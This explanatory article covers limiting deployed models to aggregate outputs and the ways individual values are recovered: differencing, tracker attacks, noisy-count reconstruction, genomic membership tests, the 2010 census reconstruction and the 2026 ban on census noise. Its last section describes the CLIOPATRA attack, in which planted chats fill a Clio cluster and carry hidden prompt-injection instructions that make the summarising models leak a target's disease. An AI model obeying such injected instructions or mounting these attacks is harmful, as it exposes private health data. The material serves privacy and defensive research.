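# Restricting which kinds of prediction a deployed AI model may output

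## What it means to restrict a model's predictions, and whom the restriction is meant to stop

An output restriction is a rule or mechanism that lets an AI model give some kinds of prediction but not others. Organisations adopt such restrictions when a model can produce answers that are useful in one form and dangerous in another. A health agency may need to know how many people in a district are likely to fall ill, but have no good reason to know which ones. The maker of an app that describes photographs to blind users may want it to describe a stranger's clothes and expression but not name the stranger. In both cases the model, or the data behind it, usually contains enough information to make the withheld prediction.

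Most restrictions of this kind take one of two forms. The first allows aggregate outputs (predictions or statistics about a group) but blocks individual-level outputs (those about one person or record). Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising what people discuss with its Claude models, follows this pattern. The second allows descriptive outputs, which state someone's attributes, but blocks identifying outputs, which name the person or single them out.

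The running example is a hospital whose model gives every patient a score between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the patient will die within thirty days. The hospital may publish only the average score for each ward. On Monday the public page for a ward of twenty patients shows 0.30. The model computed twenty separate scores to produce that average, and the hospital can recompute them at any time. The hospital might also release short case descriptions for teaching, such as "a retired teacher in her eighties with kidney failure", under a rule that forbids including names.

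### Where a restriction can be enforced

The hospital could enforce its rule at five places, which differ a good deal in how hard they are to undo.

| Place | What the hospital does | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It trains the model on ward totals and never on single patients. | Someone must obtain patient records and train again. |
| Output layer | It adds a last stage to the model that averages the scores before anything comes out. | Someone with a copy of the model must read the values one step earlier. |
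| Filter or refusal | A second program blocks answers about single patients, or extra training makes the model decline to give them. | An outsider must find a wording that gets through; an owner deletes the filter or trains the refusal away. |
| Query interface | The model stays on the hospital's server, which answers only for wards above a minimum group size, the smallest group for which it will release a figure. | An outsider must work out the scores from permitted answers; an owner changes a setting. |
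| Licence or contract | Users promise not to seek or use individual scores. | A user breaks the promise and hopes that nobody checks; a later owner rewrites the terms. |

Only the choice of training data removes the ability to make the forbidden prediction, and it can do so without ruining the permitted one. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how groups of people answer survey questions. Its makers used no interviews or individual training records, yet it got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases, against 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The hospital would lose more by this choice, since its doctors presumably want the individual scores for treatment.

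Refusals are the weaker kind of barrier because they leave the model able to make the restricted predictions. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), alignment training, which teaches a model to decline requests, alters its "behavioral disposition and output style" but leaves its factual knowledge and core abilities in place. A model trained this way could still score a single patient, though it is unlikely to do so when someone asks in the ordinary way.

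### Three parties and four routes to failure

Whether a restriction is good enough depends on who wants the withheld prediction. An outsider can only send queries or read what the hospital publishes. A legitimate user, such as a bed manager, is entitled to see the ward averages but may draw conclusions from them that they don't support. The provider, or a government with power over the provider, controls the system and can change what it is used for.

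The outsider can use two methods. The first is a reconstruction attack, which recovers withheld individual values from the outputs that the system allows. Suppose that on Tuesday the ward admits one more patient and its average rises to 0.32. If the other twenty scores have stayed the same, the new patient's score is 21 × 0.32 − 20 × 0.30, or 0.72. The second method is linking with other data, which can attach a name to that score. For example, a neighbour who saw the ambulance can identify the new patient. What an attacker already knows from elsewhere is called auxiliary information, and using it to connect a nameless record or description to the person it concerns is called re-identification. An attacker could identify the retired teacher with kidney failure in the same way if only one such woman lives in the town.

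The bed manager could misread a permitted output by taking an average risk of 0.30 to mean that each patient has a 30% chance of dying. The average would be the same if six patients had a 90% chance and fourteen had about a 4% chance, and a manager who spread nursing time evenly over the ward would give those six too little. A filter or interface would not catch this mistake, because nobody has broken a rule.

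*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) shows how little a group description can reveal about one member. The researchers interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, it matched 60.4% of that person's answers. Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample would have matched 59.3%. With the person's interview and answers to other survey questions, the model matched 72.8%, not far below the 79.5% that people matched when they answered again two weeks later. The study predicted attitudes, not death risks, and a group description would reveal more about each patient in a ward whose patients are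 all alike. Still, demographic facts improved on the most common answer by only about one percentage point, while the individual material improved on it by more than thirteen, which is why individual-level outputs need protection.

The provider or the government can get around the restriction most simply, by changing the rules rather than attacking the system. The hospital's board may decide to send individual scores to an insurer, a ministry may order their release, or a company may buy the hospital along with its servers. The barriers to this are mostly legal, in particular purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one.

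### Function creep

A system's purpose often changes without any announcement, which is usually called function creep. The term was used for years without a careful definition until Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, proposed "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change must be transformative, so that the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, yet imperceptible, so that each step looks like a little more of the same. It is contestable because people had reason to argue about it but did not notice that they did. According to a summary of Koops's argument in Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, an innovation may change a system just as much as function creep does, but its promoters acknowledge that the change needs discussion.

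The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds. Its operator may later use it to track attendance, or to detect whether workers wear masks and keep their distance. In the hospital, the use might change in even smaller steps: managers use the averages to plan staffing, then ask for a list of the patients behind the highest average, then consult the list when they decide whom to discharge.

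On Koops's definition, a law that openly ordered the hospital to hand over its scores would not be function creep, though it would end the restriction just as surely. A change of rule is therefore the wider category. Writers also disagree about how unusual creep is. According to the research group KIM HfG Karlsruhe, an essay by Arif Kornweitz argues that creep is not a technical exception, because people build algorithmic systems to serve many functions and such systems normally change function as they operate. This seems more persuasive for a general-purpose language model than for a score with one clinical use. Where it holds, people will have to actively maintain a restriction tied to the original purpose, since nothing in the system itself keeps it to that purpose.

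### An access scheme that separates group answers from individual ones

The interview study also gives an example of a restriction and how it changed. The first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), described an "agent bank" of 1,052 simulated people. Each agent was a language model given one participant's full interview transcript and told to answer as that participant. The interviews covered family history, politics, experiences of arrest and many other topics, and participants knew that full anonymity was hard to achieve.

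The paper describes three settings that a provider of such a bank can adjust: which tasks users may submit, how the answers come back, and who may ask. It combines these into two levels of access. Academic researchers who signed a usage agreement would get aggregated answers to fixed tasks, such as the survey questions in the study, and could ask about subpopulations. Researchers who wanted to ask the agents their own questions and see each agent's answer would have to state their purpose and the possible harm to participants. If Stanford approved, their programs could send questions through an API. Stanford would keep the transcripts private, apart from a sample to show their format, and log how people used the system.

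In the terms of the table above, this is a restriction at the query interface combined with a contract. The authors acknowledged that probing questions could identify a participant even without the raw data, and that someone might manipulate an agent into making defamatory statements and attribute them to the real person. They also expected attempts at jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model to break its rules. They did not discuss the plan's lack of a minimum size for the subpopulations. Without a minimum, a researcher could compare two overlapping groups, as the outsider compared Monday's ward with Tuesday's.

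The access rules have since changed. In 2024, researchers could get only group figures for the fixed surveys, while individual answers were available for open questions. In the version of November 2026, Park and colleagues make the code and all aggregate results openly available. Researchers can also apply, for academic use, for each participant's de-identified answers to the fixed surveys, along with each simulation's answers and a table of demographics. Park and colleagues have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them to the public, and the data statement no longer mentions an API for custom questions. Auxiliary information might link a person's demographics and well over a hundred survey answers to a name, so protecting participants' privacy now depends on the application process rather than on averaging.

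Withholding the interviews entirely looks justified. The revised paper estimates that they state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions studying full time, for instance, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Trimming the transcripts would have done little, because deleting a random 80% of each one lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

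Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of consumers, and a fourth holds equity in it. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported that the company was valued at $2 billion and that CVS Health had used 400,000 simulated people to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Although the method is now used commercially, the authors say that Stanford holds the study's data, that participants consented only to academic research, and that nobody will use the interviews commercially. Participants can withdraw, and Stanford has promised to honour requests for deletion for 25 years.

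*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, lists over-reliance on the agents as a risk alongside harm to privacy and reputation. The access levels address those two harms but don't keep a researcher from trusting an aggregate answer too much.

### What "reliably" has to mean

The fair test of reliability against an outsider is how much better they can estimate a patient's score than if that patient's record had been left out. Reliability cannot require that the published figures reveal nothing about anyone, because a person who learns that a ward's average is high learns something about every patient in it, and would have learned nearly the same if any one patient's record had been missing. The test has to allow for any number of permitted queries and any auxiliary information the outsider might plausibly have. It also has to hold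 for the most exposed patient, since an attack that succeeds on only one person in twenty still harms that person. For descriptive outputs, the corresponding measure is how often someone can identify the right person from the description.

The bed manager's case requires a different kind of evidence, because examining the number 0.30 cannot establish whether people will misuse it. A study would have to measure how often users make decisions about individuals that a group figure cannot support, and whether a warning or a different presentation makes them do so less often. How low that rate must be depends on how the decisions affect people.

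No mechanism can completely prevent a provider or a government from expanding what is predicted, because whoever holds the patient records can always train a new model. A restriction can still make the change expensive, require the consent of someone outside the organisation, or make the change visible early enough for those affected to object. Evidence of whether restrictions do this has to come from what providers and governments did once they had a reason to want more predictions. For the hospital, the practical questions are who besides the board can block a new use of the scores, and how soon a patient would hear of it.

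## Releasing only group averages, and how individual values are recovered

Statisticians use the term "differencing" for the outsider's comparison of Monday's ward with Tuesday's. A user who can choose the groups doesn't have to wait for a new admission. Suppose the hospital's system reports the average risk score for any group of ten or more patients. The user asks about ten patients and gets 0.20, then asks about the same ten plus Maria and gets 0.25. Maria's score is 11 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.20 = 2.75 − 2.00 = 0.75.

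In general, if n people average a, and the same people plus one more average b, the additional person's value is

x = (n + 1)b − na.

Large groups give no protection if the averages are exact. When a group of 500 gains one member, anyone who knows both averages and both group sizes can calculate the new member's value, just as they could if a group of 10 gained one.

Rounding makes the recovered score less precise. If the system rounds to two decimals, each average may be off by up to 0.005, and the multiplication enlarges that error. If the maximum rounding error is h, the result can be off by (n + 1)h + nh, or (2n + 1)h. For Maria this is 21 × 0.005 = 0.105, so her score is between 0.645 and 0.855, still clearly high. With 100 other patients the possible error grows to 1.005, and the attack yields nothing, because every score is already known to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker can recover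 some of the precision by repeating the pair of questions with different groups of other patients. Each pair gives another range, and Maria's score must lie in all of them.

### Getting past a minimum group size

A minimum of ten did not protect Maria, because both groups met it. A minimum is even easier to get around when users can supply the records. A database contains a fixed set of people, but a model will score any record it is given. Suppose the hospital offers a tool that takes at least ten patient records and returns their average score. An insurer that already holds Maria's medical record can upload it ten times, and the average will be her score. If the tool rejects duplicates, the insurer can change a field that the model ignores, such as the admission number, in each copy. The attack on Clio in the next section also gets around a minimum group size.

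Operators of statistical databases knew in the 1970s that a minimum group size was too weak on its own, so they added a maximum. In a database of N people with a minimum of k, the system answers only for groups of between k and N − k members. Without the maximum, a user could ask about everyone, then about everyone except Maria, and work out her value from the two answers. *The Tracker* (1979), by Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz, showed that both limits together also fail. A tracker is a permitted group that a user combines with a forbidden one to work out the answer for the forbidden group.

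Write q(G) for the total score of group G, which a user gets by multiplying its average by its size. Let C be the forbidden group, T the tracker and T′ everyone outside T. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or T′) − q(T) − q(T′).

The first two totals together count everybody once and the members of C a second time. Subtracting the last two removes everybody once, which leaves the total for C.

A hospital with 400 patients might answer queries only about groups of 20 to 380. An attacker wants the score of the only retired teacher with kidney failure, and uses the 210 patients who arrived through the emergency department as a tracker. Their scores total 58.00, and those of the other 190 patients total 31.00. The attacker then asks for the totals for "emergency patients or retired teachers with kidney failure", which is 58.00, and "other patients or retired teachers with kidney failure", which is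 31.64. The teacher's score is 58.00 + 31.64 − 58.00 − 31.00 = 0.64. The attacker didn't need to know how she arrived, and every group queried had at least 190 members.

This works with any tracker that has between 2k and N − 2k members, because all four groups then always fall within the limits. Such a tracker can exist only if k is at most a quarter of N, or 100 in this hospital. Denning, Denning and Schwartz also described a version with two overlapping trackers that works for k up to a third of N. To block both methods, the hospital would have to refuse every group smaller than 134 or larger than 266, which would leave few wards or diagnoses available to query.

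The hospital could instead keep a record of past questions and refuse any new one that would let someone calculate an individual value. Two users who share their answers can defeat this, and checking every possible combination quickly becomes impractical. A refusal can also reveal information if the system refuses only when the true answer would expose an individual value.

Publishers of fixed tables have a similar problem, since a reader who knows a county's total and the figures for all but one of its towns can work out the missing figure by subtraction. North Carolina's state budget office notes that hiding one value therefore often means hiding values in other tables too, which creates "cascading data gaps" (NC OSBM, 2026).

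### Why many accurate answers reveal almost everything

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that slightly wrong answers don't solve the problem either. In their setting each of n people has one secret bit, dᵢ, which is 0 or 1. For the hospital, it could be 1 for every patient whose score is above 0.5. A user names any set S of patients and asks how many have a 1. The system may distort its reply r(S), but by no more than E:

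|r(S) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E, where the sum runs over the patients in S.

If the hospital's counts are never off by more than E, a user who asks about every possible set of patients can write down a list of bits, one per patient, that is wrong for at most 4E patients. With 400 patients and an E of 5, the list is right for at least 380.

In the proof, the user finds any list of bits whose count for each set is within E of the reply. At least one such list exists, because the true list qualifies. For the set of patients who have a 1 in the user's list but a true value of 0, the list's count is the size of the set and the true count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same reply, so the set has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, at most 2E patients have a 0 in the list but a true value of 1, so the list has at most 4E errors in total.

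A group of 400 people has more subsets than there are atoms in the universe, so nobody can ask about them all. The more practical part of the theorem concerns a user with an ordinary computer. If E is much smaller than √n (formally, E = o(√n)), roughly n(log n)² questions about random sets are enough to recover all but a vanishing share of the bits. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about a tenth of the patients. On a randomly chosen set, its mistakes partly cancel, but its count will typically still differ from the true count by an amount on the order of √n. When the system's own errors are much smaller than that, a random question has a fair chance of ruling out the bad list. Enough questions rule out almost all bad lists, and linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of inequalities, finds a good one without trying every list.

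Rounding, deliberate noise and an inaccurate model all fail to protect individual values if their errors stay small and users can ask many varied questions. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the population, so a system that reports shares of the whole population to well within one percentage point, for any group a user names, risks revealing individual values. A provider has to accept larger errors or answer far fewer questions. Dinur and Nissim also showed that when the number of questions is limited, noise of about the square root of that number can be enough to protect individual values.

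Real systems seldom let users pick arbitrary sets of people directly, but users can often build such sets from the queries they are allowed. Aloni Cohen and Nissim did this in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2020), an attack on Diffix, a commercial query system whose maker had offered a reward for breaking it. Diffix added more noise to its answers when a query had more conditions, so Cohen and Nissim used arithmetic on customers' ID numbers to select random-looking groups with very few conditions. This kept the noise low enough for the method to work.

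### Differential privacy

Three years after the theorem, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a way to measure how much a system's answers reveal, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). A system M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

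Some versions add a small failure probability, δ, to the right-hand side. The inequality expresses the previous section's test of reliability against an outsider mathematically, and it holds whatever else the outsider knows.

The usual way to satisfy differential privacy is to add random noise in proportion to the most that one record can change the answer. Adding or removing a patient changes a total of risk scores by at most 1, so the hospital can add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. If Maria's two totals of 2.00 and 2.75 each get separate noise at ε = 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2, which is far too large for anyone to make out the true difference of 0.75. The noise reduces accuracy mainly for small groups. It shifts the average by about 0.00014 for a region with 10,000 patients,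 but by about 0.07 for a ward of twenty, which is a lot when the true average is 0.30.

The value of ε matters a lot because it is an exponent. In the table, an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Maria's record is in the data, and each row shows the highest probability that the answers could justify for a given ε.

| ε | Factor (e^ε) | Highest justified probability, starting from 1% |
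|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 25 | about 7 × 10^10 | over 99.9999% |

These are upper bounds, and an actual attack may fall far below them. But at ε = 25 the guarantee no longer rules out any result an attacker would want, so any protection has to come from the details of the system.

A system can reach 25 without anyone choosing that value, because losses add up over queries. If one answer satisfies the definition with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂. Under this property, called composition, twenty-five answers at ε = 1 have a total of 25. Losses add up because an attacker can ask similar questions repeatedly and average the noise away. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan (2010) proved a better bound for long series of small losses. By the simple rule, 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01 add up to 100, but by the better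 bound they add up to about 6.3 if the provider accepts a failure probability of one in a million. Under either rule, to keep a promise about the total, a provider has to set a budget and stop answering when users have used it up. Jun Tang and colleagues found in 2017 that Apple's system for collecting usage data on Macs kept the loss for each item at 1 or 2 but allowed a total of up to 16 a day.

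The guarantee also depends on how many records one person can contribute. If the insurer uploads ten copies of Maria's record, the total is 7.5, and noise meant to hide one record still lets the insurer estimate her score to within about 0.14. Adding the noise during training doesn't help either. It protects the patients whose records the model was trained on, but the finished model still outputs a score for any record someone submits, including Maria's.

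The noise reduces accuracy much more in some models than in others. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, reports that the accuracy of a simple model for recognising handwritten digits fell only from 92.42% to 91.78% at an ε of about 8. A more complex model that estimates the release year of songs explained a third of the variation without noise and none of it with noise, at an ε of about 0.48 for each of its decision trees.

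### Finding a person in pooled genetic data

In 2008, medical researchers learned that averages they had been publishing for years could reveal information about individual patients. Genetic studies of disease compare the DNA of several hundred or several thousand patients with that of healthy people at hundreds of thousands of sites where human DNA commonly varies. Researchers routinely posted the frequency of each variant among the patients because they assumed that frequencies from a large group would not reveal who was in it.

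Nils Homer and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008). Their method needs a DNA profile of the target, the frequencies in the pool and the frequencies in a similar reference population. For each site they computed

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|,

where Y is the target's own value (0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many copies of the variant the person has), P is the frequency in the reference population and M the frequency in the pool. D is positive when the target is closer to the pool. One person can shift a frequency in a pool of 1,000 by no more than a thousandth, so a single site is almost worthless as evidence. Averaged over hundreds of thousands of sites, however, the tiny shifts add up, and a standard statistical test shows whether the average of D is above zero.

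Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known people in the laboratory and detected individuals who had contributed less than 0.1% of a mixture. Their main interest was forensic, but they pointed out that the same test could be applied to the frequencies published in studies. If everyone in a study group has diabetes, showing that someone belongs to the group reveals that they have diabetes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded within weeks by taking pooled results off its public websites and requiring researchers to apply for them. Later work confirmed the danger but found it narrower than it first seemed. Rosemary Braun and colleagues (2009) found that the test wrongly placed many people in a pool when their ancestry differed from that of the pool or the reference group. Sriram Sankararaman and colleagues (2009) calculated how many genetic sites a study of a given size could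 publish before detection became reliable. In 2018 the NIH reopened most pooled results to everyone but kept the application process for studies it considered sensitive.

In Sankararaman's calculation, as in Dinur and Nissim's theorem, the risk depends mainly on how many figures a study publishes per participant. The attacker also needs the target's DNA profile. Such profiles were rare in 2008 but are less so now that millions of people have bought genetic tests.

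### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count, nearly 500 for each of the country's 309 million residents. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas in the census, some of which had only one inhabitant. To protect privacy, the bureau had swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. Otherwise, it assumed that tables were safer to publish than lists of individuals.

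Abowd, Adams, Ashmead and colleagues (2023), many of them current or former Census Bureau staff, tested that idea in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They treated each published count as an equation. For example, a block might have three residents. One table shows a woman of 34, a man of 36 and a woman of 71. A second shows that the man and one of the women are Asian and the other woman is white. A third shows that the only white resident is over 65. Only one set of three people fits all three tables, so the woman of 34 must be Asian. The team used software to solve such equations for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables, and produced a record for each resident with block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

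An attacker can tell from the published tables alone that the reconstruction is exact in 70% of the blocks, where 97 million people live. The reconstructed records have no names, so the team matched their block, sex and age against lists of named people, then checked the results against the confidential census forms. In earlier work, the bureau estimated that an attacker could correctly re-identify 52 million people with the commercial lists available around 2010, and 179 million with a highly accurate list.

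These figures met two objections. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give different identities to the same records. That cannot be right for the 70% of blocks with only one solution, but it remains a fair point about the other 30%, which hold more than two thirds of the population.

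Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised a more basic problem in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022). The bureau had reported that about 46% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on all five characteristics, without asking how many would have matched by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks with people whose age and sex they drew at random from national figures. About 53% of these invented people matched the age and sex of someone on the block. When they also gave everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, about 41% matched on all five characteristics, nearly as many as in the bureau's reconstruction. They compared the bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group.

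The bureau replied by looking at people for whom guessing fails. In the exactly reconstructed blocks, Abowd and colleagues identified 3.4 million people who were the only resident of their sex and age on the block and whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them, but the attack got their race and ethnicity right 95% of the time. Travis Dick and colleagues (2023), most of them outside the bureau, also beat a random baseline with a method that ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be correct.

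Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the average match rate, and the bureau should not have presented it without a baseline. The later result is still enough to show that the 2010 method failed the most exposed people, who were members of local minorities. How much harm it would do them is less clear. Race and ethnicity are often visible to anyone who meets a person, although a reconstruction supplies them for millions of people at once. (Accurate tables can also help someone target a whole neighbourhood without identifying anybody, which a later section covers.)

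For the 2020 census, the bureau switched to differential privacy. It set ε at 19.61 for the tables that states use to draw voting districts, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million, a very weak formal guarantee. But when Abowd and colleagues ran their attack on data protected this way, it no longer worked, presumably because the bureau had spread that privacy budget over many tables and added noise to each.

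### The dispute over noise in the 2030 census

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned the method at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), forbids "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The bureaus must prefer coarsening, which means rounding, merging groups or giving ranges, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the bureau can use neither its 2010 protection nor its 2020 one. Figures already published stay as they are.

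The department argues that noise has undermined confidence in its figures. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" but gave no examples when asked. Early tests of the 2020 system had already alarmed researchers and state officials who use the data, and Alabama sued to stop it. The 2020 state totals that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress had no added noise, but the counts for the smaller areas used to draw electoral districts did.

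Abowd, who led the switch to differential privacy as the bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening would reduce the detail of the 2030 redistricting data so drastically that most mapmakers would probably find them unusable. He has a stake in the argument, but the mathematics supports him. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, likewise argues that banning noise does not remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Without noise, the bureau can defend against reconstruction only by publishing fewer or vaguer figures, chosen so that nobody can subtract one from another to recover individual values. Five data and research organisations concluded in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the result will be less privacy, less usable data or both. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data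 Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the bureau itself has called insufficient.

Some critics also suspect a political motive. Georgetown CCF's *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) quotes the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, as saying that even with a citizenship question it would be "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" as long as the bureau used differential privacy. Georgetown CCF infers that one goal of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. The quotation shows only what one group outside the government wanted, and the order leaves census confidentiality laws in force. But the concern has some basis, because the government is considering a citizenship question for 2030, as Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted*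 in October.

Courts have not settled whether the Census Bureau may add noise to its statistics. In September 2025, America First Legal, a conservative law group, challenged the use of differential privacy in the 2020 census, but its clients dropped that claim when they refiled the case, according to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026). The refiled case challenged only imputation, the practice of estimating residents for addresses that did not respond. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed it in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026) because the plaintiffs lacked standing and had sued too late. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, but the appeal will not decide whether the bureau may use noise.

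As of December 2026, the order stands and nobody knows what will replace the 2020 system. The bureau plans to release trial data for public comment in mid-2027, and a new administration could revoke the order before the count. The American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly survey, is due to complete its own change of method by 2029. The survey's data releases have already been delayed. In August, the bureau left the release date of the one-year figures open because of the order. On 4 December, it said it was working towards releasing the five-year figures in January 2027 (Census Bureau, 2026).

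### When averaging before export is enough

The attacks so far need several related answers, but this does not show that an organisation is safe if it processes its data internally and releases only the result. Samuelson, an executive at the company Integrated Quantum Technologies, makes a strong claim of such safety for a system that uses no noise. A program inside the organisation compresses each record into a few numbers and sends only those to the outside computers that train and run the model. He argues that nobody can reverse the compression, because many different records could have produced the same numbers.

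Even if that is true, the exported numbers can still reveal a prediction about each person, because the system exports one set of numbers per record and does not combine records from different people. In Samuelson's test with handwritten digits, the program reduced each image of 784 pixels to two numbers, from which a simple model recognised the digit 98.61% of the time. An outsider could not redraw the image but could tell which digit it showed. If the hospital compressed patient records this way to predict deaths, the exported numbers would contain each patient's risk score in a slightly different form. The training method also pulls records with the same outcome close together, so an attacker who knew what happened to a few patients could guess the others' outcomes from the clusters they fell in.

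Averaging over patients before export is a better idea because it keeps the separate scores out of the exported data. A single average can't be reversed, because countless sets of scores would produce it. But Maria's two averages together gave her score exactly, even though neither could be reversed alone. Whether averaging prevents attribution depends on what else the attacker can ask or already knows.

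Releasing only group averages works reasonably well when the hospital fixes the groups in advance, puts each patient in only one of them and publishes the figures once, because no average can then be subtracted from another to reveal one patient's score. If the hospital publishes again the next month, many patients must have joined and left each group, because a single change makes the attack on the Tuesday admission possible again. Users must not be able to add records of their own. The attacker must not already know the other scores in the group, because a doctor who has seen nineteen of the twenty can calculate the last one from the average. The scores must also vary, since a ward average of 0.99 means that nobody on the ward has a low risk. Finally, the hospital must publish far fewer figures than it has patients, which the 2010 census and the genetic studies did not do.

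A quarterly report with one figure per ward can meet these conditions if the wards are large and busy. A service that answers whatever its users ask can meet them only if it adds noise, limits how much each person's records can affect the answers, and stops answering when the privacy budget runs out.

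## Summaries of user conversations written by language models

A company can have a language model sort its chatbot's conversations into groups and write a short description of each group, because averages reveal little about what people discuss. Nobody can subtract one description from another, so most of the arithmetic in the previous section does not apply. But a description can repeat a detail from a single conversation, and the model processes text that an attacker may have written.

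Anthropic introduced Clio, its system for summarizing user conversations, in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic uses it to study how people use Claude and to find abuse. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how it works in *Clio*. Suppose Maria asks Claude whether to worry about a new cough, and mentions that she is 61 and has had lung cancer.

1. A small model reads her conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants. Anthropic calls the answer a facet. The model's instructions tell it to omit names, places and other identifying details, so Maria's facet might be "advice about a cough in someone with a history of lung cancer".
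2. Another program turns each facet into a list of numbers, so that facets with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an algorithm groups them into clusters.
3. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the facets in each remaining cluster, with some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again under instructions to leave out private information.
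5. A model acting as auditor rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2.

Only the third step is a fixed rule, and the other barriers depend on a model following its instructions. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to free text, so they relied on several imperfect layers and acknowledged that these might fail together.

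Anthropic researchers audited 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. They counted information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people. A model that had correctly judged 98% of a difficult set of test examples did the checking. The audit has the same weakness as the fifth step, because both depend on a model recognising private information. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* nevertheless tells users that testing has validated that the outputs contain "no identifiable private information".

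### Filling a cluster with planted chats

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker is an outsider who wants to learn which disease someone has. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, knows the minimum cluster size, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker can also send chats to the assistant and read the published descriptions.

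If the minimum is 50, the attacker sends 49 chats about a 61-year-old woman with a cough. If Maria's chat lands in the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. Otherwise Clio drops the cluster. Because the attacker's chats name no disease, any disease in the description almost certainly comes from Maria's. The insurer in the previous section got past a minimum in much the same way, by uploading Maria's record ten times.

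An ordinary summary of these 50 chats would describe what they have in common and leave out her cancer. So the attacker also hides instructions for Clio's models in the planted chats, a technique called prompt injection. The first model copies the instructions into the facets instead of omitting them. The second model then treats them as part of its task and includes the medical history in its description.

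Annamalai and colleagues tested this attack on 100 invented medical chats, which Claude had written from synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases. They attacked each chat separately, hiding it among 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. They ran Clio with four families of models. Guessing the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone gave the right answer for 22% of the targets.

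| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted cluster | Disease recovered, with guesses where needed | Attacker confident of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |

The last column, which matters most, covers the cases where the attacker found a matching description that named a disease. Only one of those 121 answers was wrong. With Claude, the attacker could not learn most people's diseases but knew which 17 answers to trust.

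Clio's first barrier let personal details through even without an attack. Claude left the disease in 49% of the facets, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. Claude's instructions give names, places and contact details as examples of what to omit. A disease alone doesn't identify anyone, but the attacker links it to Maria by building the cluster around facts about her.

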